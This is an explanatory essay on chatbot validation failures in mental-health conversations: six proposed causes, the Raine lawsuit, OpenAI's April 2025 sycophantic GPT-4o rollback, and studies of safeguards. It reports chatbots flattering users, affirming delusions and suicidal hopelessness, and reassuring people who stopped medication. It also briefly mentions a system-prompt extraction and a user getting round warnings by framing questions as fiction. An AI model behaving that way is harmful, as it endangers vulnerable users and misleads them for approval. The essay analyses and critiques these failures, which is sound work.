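# Matching chatbot mental-health safeguards to the causes of validation failures

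## Validation failures and their proposed causes

A validation failure is a chatbot reply that affirms a user's delusion, hopelessness or harmful plan instead of questioning it or pointing the user to help. Such failures can happen in general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and in companion products such as Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters. They drew wide attention in 2024 and 2025, when users and relatives described delusions that had grown over weeks of chatting, and parents sued over the deaths of teenagers Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT.

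OpenAI, Character.AI and other companies responded with safeguards, which are changes to a model, product, access rule or company process meant to prevent or limit such replies. Each safeguard depends on an assumption about why the failures happen. For example, a reminder to take a break can help only if long sessions contribute to the failures, and training a model to answer users in psychosis can help only if its earlier training didn't cover this. A safeguard's *presupposed cause* is the cause that must be contributing to the failures for the safeguard to work. There are six main candidate causes.

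### Feelings, beliefs and plans

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that the number plates on her street have carried messages for her all week, and that she has stopped sleeping to write them down. A reply that fails by validating her belief would be, "You've picked up on something most people walk straight past. Send me the plates and we'll work out the code." A better reply would be, "That sounds exhausting and frightening. I don't see any sign that the plates carry messages for you, and going without sleep can make coincidences feel deliberate. Who could be with you tonight? Could you ring a doctor today?"

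Suppose a man who has lost his job writes that his family would be better off without him. A chatbot that replies "After everything you've carried, it makes sense to be done" affirms his hopelessness. A better reply takes the pain seriously and disputes the conclusion: "I'm sorry it has got this bad. Deep distress can make that thought feel like a fact about your family, and it isn't one. Are you thinking about suicide? If you're in the US, you can call or text 988 right now, and please tell someone near you." Mentioning 988, the US crisis line, is a *referral*, which means telling the user about a hotline, clinician or other human help.

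Therapists often use "validation" to mean acknowledging what a person feels, which is good, and both of the better replies do this. A reply fails when it endorses the belief, the person's judgment of their own life, or the plan that accompanies the feeling.

In practice, people disagree about whether a chatbot has validated a person's beliefs. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinically experienced raters coded 185 reports of harm that users and relatives had sent to a support group. Before a third rater settled disputes, the pairs agreed on whether validation had occurred in 73.5% of reports. Their kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters worked from short written recollections, which must have been harder to judge than the chats themselves.

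The right response to a delusion is also not obvious. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that contradicting one outright often does no good. A sample reply in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) nonetheless partly contradicts a user who believes that aircraft are stealing and inserting thoughts. The reply first acknowledges that the user is scared, then states plainly that no aircraft or outside force can do this, offers a few calming exercises, and suggests contacting a clinician, a friend or a crisis line.

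### How many conversations show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, around 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the user base at more than 900 million people a week in February 2026. If the shares had held until then, they would correspond to about 630,000 people in the first group and 1.35 million in each of the other two.

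The three figures overlap because one person can show several kinds of sign, so they can't be added together. They are also sensitive to small detection errors. If 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches all 700 but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will produce about 1,000 false cases, more than the number of true ones. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods change.

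These figures count conversations in which users showed certain signs. More important for judging safeguards, they do not measure how often ChatGPT answered badly or whether it caused harm. Any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill or suicidal for reasons unrelated to the product.

### How companies build and run a chatbot

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A company first trains the model on a large amount of text, from which the model learns facts and ways of writing, including how friends console each other and how a thriller builds up a conspiracy.

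*Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. First, the company trains the model on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, the company's system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Each kind of rating is a *reward signal*. OpenAI's signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it.

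The weight of each signal matters as much as its content. In a made-up example, the questioning reply to the woman with the number plates gets 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for being liked, while the flattering reply gets 0.5 and 0.9. If safety counts for 80% of the total, the questioning reply scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.58. If safety counts for only 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though the individual scores are the same.

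After post-training ends, the model stays fixed until the company trains it further or replaces it. The *context*, all the text the model reads before it replies, changes from one reply to the next. It starts with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that users do not normally see. It also contains the conversation so far, including the model's own messages, and often stored memories, which are notes the product has kept from earlier chats. A company can rewrite a system prompt in hours, but changing what the model learned in post-training requires more training or a return to an older model. Companies can also put separate software around the model, for instance to score messages for danger or to send a warning to a parent.

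### The six causes

Several of the six concern *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. The most direct explanation is *approval reward*, the idea that models validate users because training rewards replies that users like. OpenAI gave this explanation, among others, for the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, writing that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". If approval reward is the cause, failures should appear from the first message of a chat. They should also appear well outside mental health, with models praising a bad business plan as readily as they agree with a delusion, and become more common when a company gives user ratings more weight.

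The *missed recognition* account attributes validation failures to a lack of competence. The model misses signs of illness or danger, or lacks the right response to them. OpenAI relied on this account in October 2025 when it had clinicians help it teach ChatGPT to recognise distress. People suing OpenAI over other deaths and injuries partly share this view. In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT frequently fails to detect acute distress or delusions. If this account is right, failures should cluster where the signs are indirect, such as a hint, supposed fiction, or a risk that shows only across several messages. They should be rare when a user states the danger outright. Detection and response need different repairs, because improving one does not help if the model still lacks the other.

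The *learned supportive style* account is that models validate because they imitate comforting talk in their training text. This could happen even if nobody rewarded validation and the model detected the distress. People consoling a friend tend to agree first and question later, if at all. The account rests mostly on inference from how training works. Learning from bulk text and training on written ideal replies both reward imitation, and both happen before any user ratings are used. In their memorandum, the plaintiffs make a similar complaint about mannerisms that convey human-like empathy, but they treat these as a design choice rather than a by-product. If the account is right, failures should be most common in emotional conversations, less common when the same content comes up in a dry, factual register, and already present before reinforcement learning.

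In *long-conversation drift*, behaviour worsens as messages accumulate and the model stays consistent with what it has already said. Mehta and colleagues hold a version of this view, having found in the chat logs of nineteen people that chatbots' delusional messages tended to lead to more such messages. OpenAI has also called long conversations a particularly challenging setting. If this explanation is right, the same message should get a sound reply at the start of a new chat and a worse one after several hundred messages, which is unusually easy to test. Stored memory complicates the test because a new chat may draw on earlier ones. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

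The *engagement incentive* explanation places the cause with the company, which chooses validating models because they keep users coming back. The plaintiffs favour this explanation, and their memorandum describes features that foster dependency, design that pushes users to continue the exchange, and round-the-clock availability that can replace human relationships. The engagement incentive is easy to confuse with approval reward, but a company could train on user ratings because it sincerely believes a thumbs-up means a useful answer. If the engagement incentive drives the failures, they should vary with how a product earns money, and companies should be slow to adopt or quick to weaken safeguards that reduce use.

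*Isolation and prior vulnerability* differs from the other five proposed causes because it explains the harm but not the chatbot's reply. On this account, the harm depends mainly on the user's illness or lack of human contact. Mehta and colleagues describe a stronger version, which they trace to Pierre and colleagues but do not hold themselves, in which the delusion would have run much the same course whatever the chatbot wrote. Radio and television have long supplied the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. If the account is right, the same replies should leave most people unharmed, and those who are harmed should mostly have been ill or alone beforehand.

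The reports that Morrin and colleagues coded provide some evidence about that last prediction but don't settle it. A previous mental illness appears in 32.4% of all the reports and 54.7% of those from people reporting on themselves, but the form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. However, 44.9% of all the reports suggested a first episode of a new illness. Social isolation appears in 56.8%, as a consequence of the episode. Loneliness may also have preceded the episode, since companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, at 20.0%. All of these people had chosen to report harm, so the sample cannot show how often chatbot use leads to harm or whether the chatbot caused it.

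The six causes can act together, and probably do. A lonely user brings up a strange belief, a model made agreeable by training affirms it, the affirmation becomes part of the context for the next reply, and the company sees a satisfied customer who returns daily. Removing one step might stop this process or only slow it, and it is hard to tell from outside which step mattered most. Morrin and colleagues found that the reported onset of harm was concentrated between April and September 2025. They note that OpenAI's sycophantic update and memory across chats both arrived that April, while the number of users was growing. The timing is therefore consistent with approval reward, drift as the context grows longer, and the increase in chatbot use.

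### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of carelessness.

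No court has yet decided who is right, so the two sides' claims remain allegation and defence. On 3 February 2026 a judge of the San Francisco Superior Court combined the case with eleven others against OpenAI, over Matthew Raine's opposition, and paused them all until a trial judge took charge. By August that judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

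The parents' central allegation is that ChatGPT validated their son's despair by affirming his feeling that "life is meaningless" (Courthouse News, *'Suicide coach': Parents sue OpenAI for ChatGPT's role in son's death*, 2025). Approval reward would explain this only if earlier training were responsible, because the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 reached users about two weeks after he died. Learned supportive style would explain it equally well. In the complaint, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents contrast ChatGPT with a trusted human who might have shown concern and encouraged him to get professional help. A model that imitates comforting talk could reproduce such a person's warmth without their judgement.

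The simplest form of missed recognition fits poorly with both sides' accounts of the Adam Raine case. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). His parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. If either account is true, some part of the system detected the danger, but the response failed. OpenAI also says he got around warnings by presenting his questions as research for a fictional character, so recognition may have partly failed too.

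The parents put much of the blame on the company's choices. They allege that OpenAI already had the means to cut off conversations about self-harm, since it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use them. According to *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), their lawyers say they will prove that OpenAI rushed the product to market to make billions. Rushing a product out for profit is somewhat different from the engagement incentive, which would mean OpenAI favoured validating behaviour because it kept people using the product. The parents also allege this, pointing to human-like language and displays of empathy.

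The timing fits drift. The conversations ran for months, starting with homework, and the parents say that ChatGPT at first encouraged their son to think positively and changed only in January 2025. But he may have been disclosing more by then, and OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and May 2025. A decline over several months could come from the growing length of the conversation, the user's worsening state or a new version of the model.

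In its defence, OpenAI says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he told the chatbot he had reached out to people around him and been ignored. His parents say that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and drew him away from them. OpenAI thus presents his isolation as a cause of his death, while his parents attribute that isolation to the chatbot. Even if OpenAI is right about his history, that would not justify the alleged replies, because validating replies are most dangerous for people already at risk.

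In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint used selective portions of the chats. The company first submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and in December 2025 it reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Full transcripts could show whether the replies worsened as the chats grew longer and whether ChatGPT responded to plain statements of danger. But the court would need OpenAI's training records and internal correspondence to learn which reward signals shaped the model and why the company released it.

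## How to judge whether a safeguard fits a cause

Several of the six causes could explain the replies that Adam Raine's parents describe, and a safeguard against one of them may leave the others in place. Four steps help to judge whether a safeguard fits:

1. Name the safeguard's presupposed cause.
2. Find where it acts: in the model's training, in the conversation, in the rules on who may use the product, in help from outside, or in the company's goals.
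3. Before looking at any results, write down what should change if the cause is right.
4. List the people and the causes that the safeguard does not reach.

Evaluators of public programmes work in much the same way. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* recommends setting out a "theory of change", which is the chain of results a programme should produce and the assumptions behind each link. If the programme fails, evaluators can look for the link that broke.

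### A worked example

Suppose a company instructs its model to rate the user's distress before every reply. The presupposed cause is missed recognition, specifically a failure to detect distress. The safeguard acts in the conversation, through text added to the context. If the cause is right, the model should be overlooking distress in the conversations where it fails, and it should reply better when it has to rate the distress first.

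Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested both predictions. They had a language model play 30 invented users, based on 40 real cases, in 16-turn conversations with six other models. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion and one without, and both had the same planned level of distress.

The first prediction failed. In the last four turns, when the users expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others, the models rated distress as moderate in at least 88% of turns with a delusion and 94% without. But they did not always act on these ratings. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, pointed users towards help in 37.2% of these turns without a delusion and only 8.3% with one.

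The second prediction held only for users without delusions. Among the four models that had done badly, rating distress before replying cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm by 64% when the user had no delusion. When the user had one, the cut was only about 3%, calculated by multiplying the reported odds ratios. Delusional users therefore come first on the list of people this safeguard doesn't help.

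Instructing the models to first check for a delusion and draft guidance on how to respond worked better, and they confirmed delusions less often. This supports a narrower version of missed recognition, in which the models detect distress but do not treat a delusion as a reason to intervene. However, the users were simulated, and the conversations lasted 16 turns, far shorter than the weeks of chatting in many reported cases.

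The second step can also be harder than it looks, because some safeguards that seem to act outside the model depend on it. The model usually has to write a crisis-line referral, for example. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes referrals as built into the model's behaviour, and acknowledges that ChatGPT may point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. Drift in long conversations can therefore disable a safeguard meant to bring in outside help. A referral that does appear may still not be enough. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that many of its 19 participants went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot, and suggests that hotline numbers may not work for everyone.

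### Removing a cause and limiting its effects

A safeguard removes a cause if the model or company no longer has the feature that produced the failures. It limits the effects if that feature remains but fewer bad replies reach users, or the replies that do reach them cause less harm. The table gives an example of each.

| Presupposed cause | Removing it | Limiting its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Approval reward | Stop rewarding replies because users like them | Block the worst replies before users see them |
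| Missed recognition | Teach the model to notice danger and respond well | Show a crisis line in every emotional chat |
| Learned supportive style | Train on replies that comfort without agreeing | Tell the model in its system prompt to question beliefs |
| Long-conversation drift | Train the model until it stays steady in long chats | Cap the length of chats |
| Engagement incentive | Stop judging products by time spent | Have outsiders test models before release |
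| Isolation and prior vulnerability | Help the user find treatment and company | Keep people at high risk off companion products |

Workplace safety guidance makes a similar distinction. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, ranks removing a hazard at its source first and protective equipment last, because equipment works only when people use it correctly and consistently. Warnings and break reminders also work only if users act on them, and those users' judgement may already be impaired.

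Limiting safeguards can still be useful. CDC notes that removing a hazard from an existing process can be hard, and that weaker controls help while better ones are being developed. A company can add a filter to a chatbot long before it has retrained the model. CDC also warns that a substitute can bring new risks. In the simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both rarely confirmed delusions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings, scoring 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Human raters agreed only weakly about dismissiveness, so that gap is less certain than the safety results.

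In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when safeguards leave the cause in place. Each simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, hears one piece of evidence from the chatbot and updates her belief by the rules of probability. A sycophantic chatbot chooses the evidence that best supports the opinion, and may invent it. When the chatbot did this in every round, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

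Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced how often simulated users were misled, but the chatbot could still mislead them by choosing which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped, but when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, warned users were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Users were misled more often with both safeguards than with the warning alone. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths are harder to spot than invented evidence. The simulation can't show how often real people would be misled, but it shows that careful reasoning is not a complete defence.

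### Why success does not prove the cause

A filter that blocks replies affirming delusions could help whether the model learned to write such replies from user ratings or from comforting text, so its success would not show which explanation is right.

Medicine has a well-known example of this problem. Advertisements for antidepressants that act on serotonin told patients that depression might come from a serotonin shortage, and people cited the drugs' effectiveness as support for the theory. Lacasse and Leo (2005), in *Serotonin and Depression*, object that aspirin cures headaches, yet a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. They also point to trials in which drugs with little effect on serotonin worked just as well. Similarly, if two chatbot safeguards that presuppose different causes work equally well, neither result is strong evidence for the cause it presupposes.

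A treatment that works can be worth using even if the theory behind it is disputed. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?*, a response to a review that rejected the serotonin theory, argues that antidepressants' effectiveness can be judged separately from the theory, and might even support it somewhat. Likewise, a company can reasonably keep a safeguard that works without knowing why it works, but it will need the explanation to predict whether the safeguard will still work with a new model or different users.

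Measuring the step between a safeguard and its outcome can help explain why the safeguard worked or failed. Collins's *Program theory* adapts an example from Funnell and Rogers about a programme that hands out apples to improve people's health by raising their vitamin C. If nobody eats the apples, the theory remains untested. If vitamin C rises but health does not improve, the theory is wrong. If health improves without a rise in vitamin C, the apples work in some other way.

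Suppose a company trains its chatbot on clinicians' replies to help it recognise psychosis, and validation failures fall by half. If the chatbot recognises psychosis no more often than before, better detection cannot explain the improvement. The training may have made it less agreeable, or taught it to respond better to signs it could already detect.

### Calculating a safeguard's reach

A safeguard can fit its cause well and still reach few of the people in danger. Take an invented system that alerts a parent or trusted contact. Suppose that 5% of users enrol, the system detects 70% of their dangerous conversations, 80% of those pass human review, and 30% of the resulting alerts change what happens. If dangerous conversations are as common among enrolled users as among everyone else, the share of cases that the system alters is:

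0.05 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.0084, or 0.84%

Out of 100,000 dangerous conversations, 5,000 would involve enrolled users. The system would detect 3,500 of these, reviewers would pass 2,800, and 840 would turn out differently. Perfect detection would raise the 840 only to 1,200, while enrolling everyone would raise it to 16,800.

Enrolment in real parental tools varies widely. The Hill reports that parents monitor less than 1% of underage Snapchat users with the app's own tools. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teenagers had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Social Media Today. Device controls are more popular. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) describes a survey in which about half of parents used them on tablets. With the other invented figures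 unchanged, 1% enrolment would give a reach of 0.17%, and 50% enrolment would give 8.4%.

The calculation counts conversations, but one person may have several. If someone has five dangerous conversations and the system has an independent 70% chance of detecting each, it will detect at least one 99.8% of the time. But a detector that misses someone's way of writing once will probably miss it again. The 30% of alerts that change what happens may also include some that make things worse, for example if a parent reacts with anger.

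A safeguard that reaches few users might still reach many of those at risk. OpenAI says that less than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Few teenagers would see a reminder that appears after three hours, but they may include a large share of those caught up in a delusion.

### Why most flags can be false

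Many safeguards depend on a classifier, a program that sorts messages into dangerous and harmless. Its *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous messages it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless messages it leaves alone.

Suppose 1 message in 10,000 shows danger, and a hypothetical classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In a million messages, the classifier will flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. It will also wrongly flag 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 1,000. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flags, or about 8%, will be correct.

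OpenAI describes this problem as a trade-off between *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, and *recall*, another name for sensitivity. The invented rate of danger is close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, 31% of the invented classifier's flags would be correct.

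A company can catch more dangerous messages by lowering the score at which the classifier flags them, but this produces more false alarms. If sensitivity rose to 99% and specificity fell to 99%, the classifier would flag about 10,100 messages per million at the original rate, and only 1% of those would be real.

Changing the threshold also can't fix a classifier that ranks cases in the wrong order. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that researchers testing the product found crisis alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but not in certain higher-risk ones. If one score controls the alerts, any threshold low enough to catch the missed cases would also keep the unnecessary alerts.

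Real tools can be much less accurate than the invented classifier. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of algorithms for predicting these events. They calculated that if 0.01% of people died by suicide in a year, about one in a thousand flags from an algorithm slightly better than their pooled results would be correct. Predicting a future death is harder than recognising danger in what someone is writing now, but detection can also be very inaccurate. When Aquilina and colleagues used open models to detect delusions, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of turns from distressed users who had no delusion, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the turns that contained a delusion.

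How much precision a safeguard needs depends on what a flag triggers. A precision of 8% may be acceptable if the model only replies more carefully, but it would be hard to defend if every flag sent a message to a parent. Companies can test whether extra caution makes ordinary replies worse. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier signs of danger, and reports that in ordinary chats users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

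### Common errors in matching

One common error is to infer the cause of a failure from the remedy a company chose. A company may choose a remedy because it is quick, cheap or unlikely to reduce use. In October 2025 OpenAI announced retraining with clinicians, wider access to hotlines, routing of sensitive chats to safer models, and break reminders. These remedies address different causes, so we can't tell from them which cause was responsible. OpenAI also reported a 65% fall in inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm after it introduced the improved model and additional safeguards, but we can't tell from that figure how much each contributed.

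Another error is to assume that a safeguard works because it has been announced. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, with parental notifications for dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process. The figure in that title is not a detection rate, because one conversation can contain many prompts and not all of them need an alert. But if alerts often fail to arrive, the safeguard has failed before anyone can learn whether telling a parent helps.

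One company's fix also does not solve the problem across the industry. In tests by Aquilina and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns with delusional users. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41% of turns, and the three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. A safeguard that works in ChatGPT may therefore fail in a companion app built on one of those open models, and it does not help that app's users until the developer adopts it.

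## Reversing the April 2025 GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and four days later began withdrawing the update because the model flattered users. A reversal acts on the model's training by restoring the version from before the latest round. The presumed cause here is approval reward, because OpenAI partly blamed the flattery on a new reward signal based on users' ratings.

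### From rollout to reversal

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once about absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

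Other replies were dangerous. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI later acknowledged that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old prompt, which instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one, which instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman posted on Tuesday that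 free users had the earlier version and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day.

The new prompt could only limit the effects of the training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Goldman's article that an instruction not to flatter might only teach a model to avoid obvious flattery. The reversal removed whatever the latest training had added, but the restored version kept everything it had learned before that.

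### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but called this an early assessment.

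As in the example of the woman with the number plates, the weights can decide which reply scores higher. Another set of invented scores shows the weight at which the result changes. Suppose a user shares a bad plan and the model can reply honestly or agreeably. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on approval, and the agreeable reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Each reply's total is its primary score plus a weight times its approval score.

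| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.40 |

The agreeable reply scores higher once the weight on approval exceeds 0.6. The primary signal has a weight of 1 here, so that threshold is only 37.5% of the total weight.

Two changes can also make the agreeable reply win together when neither does so alone. With approval weighted at 0.5, the honest reply still wins by 1.00 to 0.95. If another change cuts the primary signal's weight from 1 to 0.8 and there is no approval signal, the honest reply wins by 0.64 to 0.40. With both changes, the agreeable reply wins by 0.85 to 0.84, which a company would miss if it tested each change only separately.

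Training can turn a small difference in score into a large change in behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here β measures how strongly the company trains the model towards higher scores. Suppose the model initially gives the agreeable reply 20% of the time, and approval has a weight of 1, so the agreeable reply scores 0.2 higher. Training with β = 5 raises its share to about 40%, and β = 10 raises it to about 65%.

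The formula also implies that approval reward can amplify a tendency to agree but not create one. If the model never writes the agreeable reply, multiplying that reply's probability has no effect.

### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users who try the new model with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

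The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had trained the model on those ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.

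Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have quantified this impression, even though its published rules discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, the company needed both a new test and a better way to act on its testers' concerns.

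### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised six changes to its process:

- It would formally review behaviour before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even if A/B tests looked good.
- It would let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase.
- It would give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing.
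- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It was also adding sycophancy tests to the launch process.
- It would better test whether models followed its published rules of behaviour.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily when training on feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

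Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 users could choose a "candid", "quirky" or "friendly" personality for the chatbot. This choice may help someone who finds flattery annoying, but a user with a delusion might well choose the most agreeable option.

There is partial evidence that OpenAI kept two other promises, on testing and communication. It concluded that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy and had to speed up its work on them, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o. This is consistent with better testing, but GPT-5 was a new model with different training, so the improvement doesn't show what the tests contributed. OpenAI also published a detailed account of its October 2025 update, including the fall it measured in inadequate replies.

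The promises about launch decisions are much harder to check. Outsiders see the updates OpenAI releases but not the ones it holds back. OpenAI also promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so a launch without one would not break the promise. The company could show that testers can now overrule good metrics by publishing an example of a launch they stopped. It would have to disclose something about its reward signals to show that it changed how it uses feedback.

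### Does training on approval produce sycophancy?

Researchers disagreed about the cause of sycophancy long before the update. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large models already agreed with users' stated opinions before any training on human preferences, and that this training neither increased nor removed the tendency (described in Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*). A year later, Sharma and colleagues found that people often preferred well-written sycophantic replies to accurate ones, and many later papers treated this preference as the main cause.

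The most direct evidence from a live product comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies Meta AI chatbot users would give a heart, or "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of a chat model, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

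Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one, although users still gave them to only about one reply in a thousand. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, safety scores also fell, and the tone became more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a validation failure can do the most damage. These results closely match the trade-off in the worked example, but Han and colleagues did not measure how often the models endorsed false beliefs.

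Their results also complicate the link between approval and validation. Users often give a heart at the end of a chat, so the models trained for approval learned to say goodbye and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They became quicker to end conversations, which a company that only wanted longer sessions would not choose. Approval can also sometimes favour a referral. In one example, the reward model gave a higher score to a reply to an unhappy user that added encouragement and a list of support resources.

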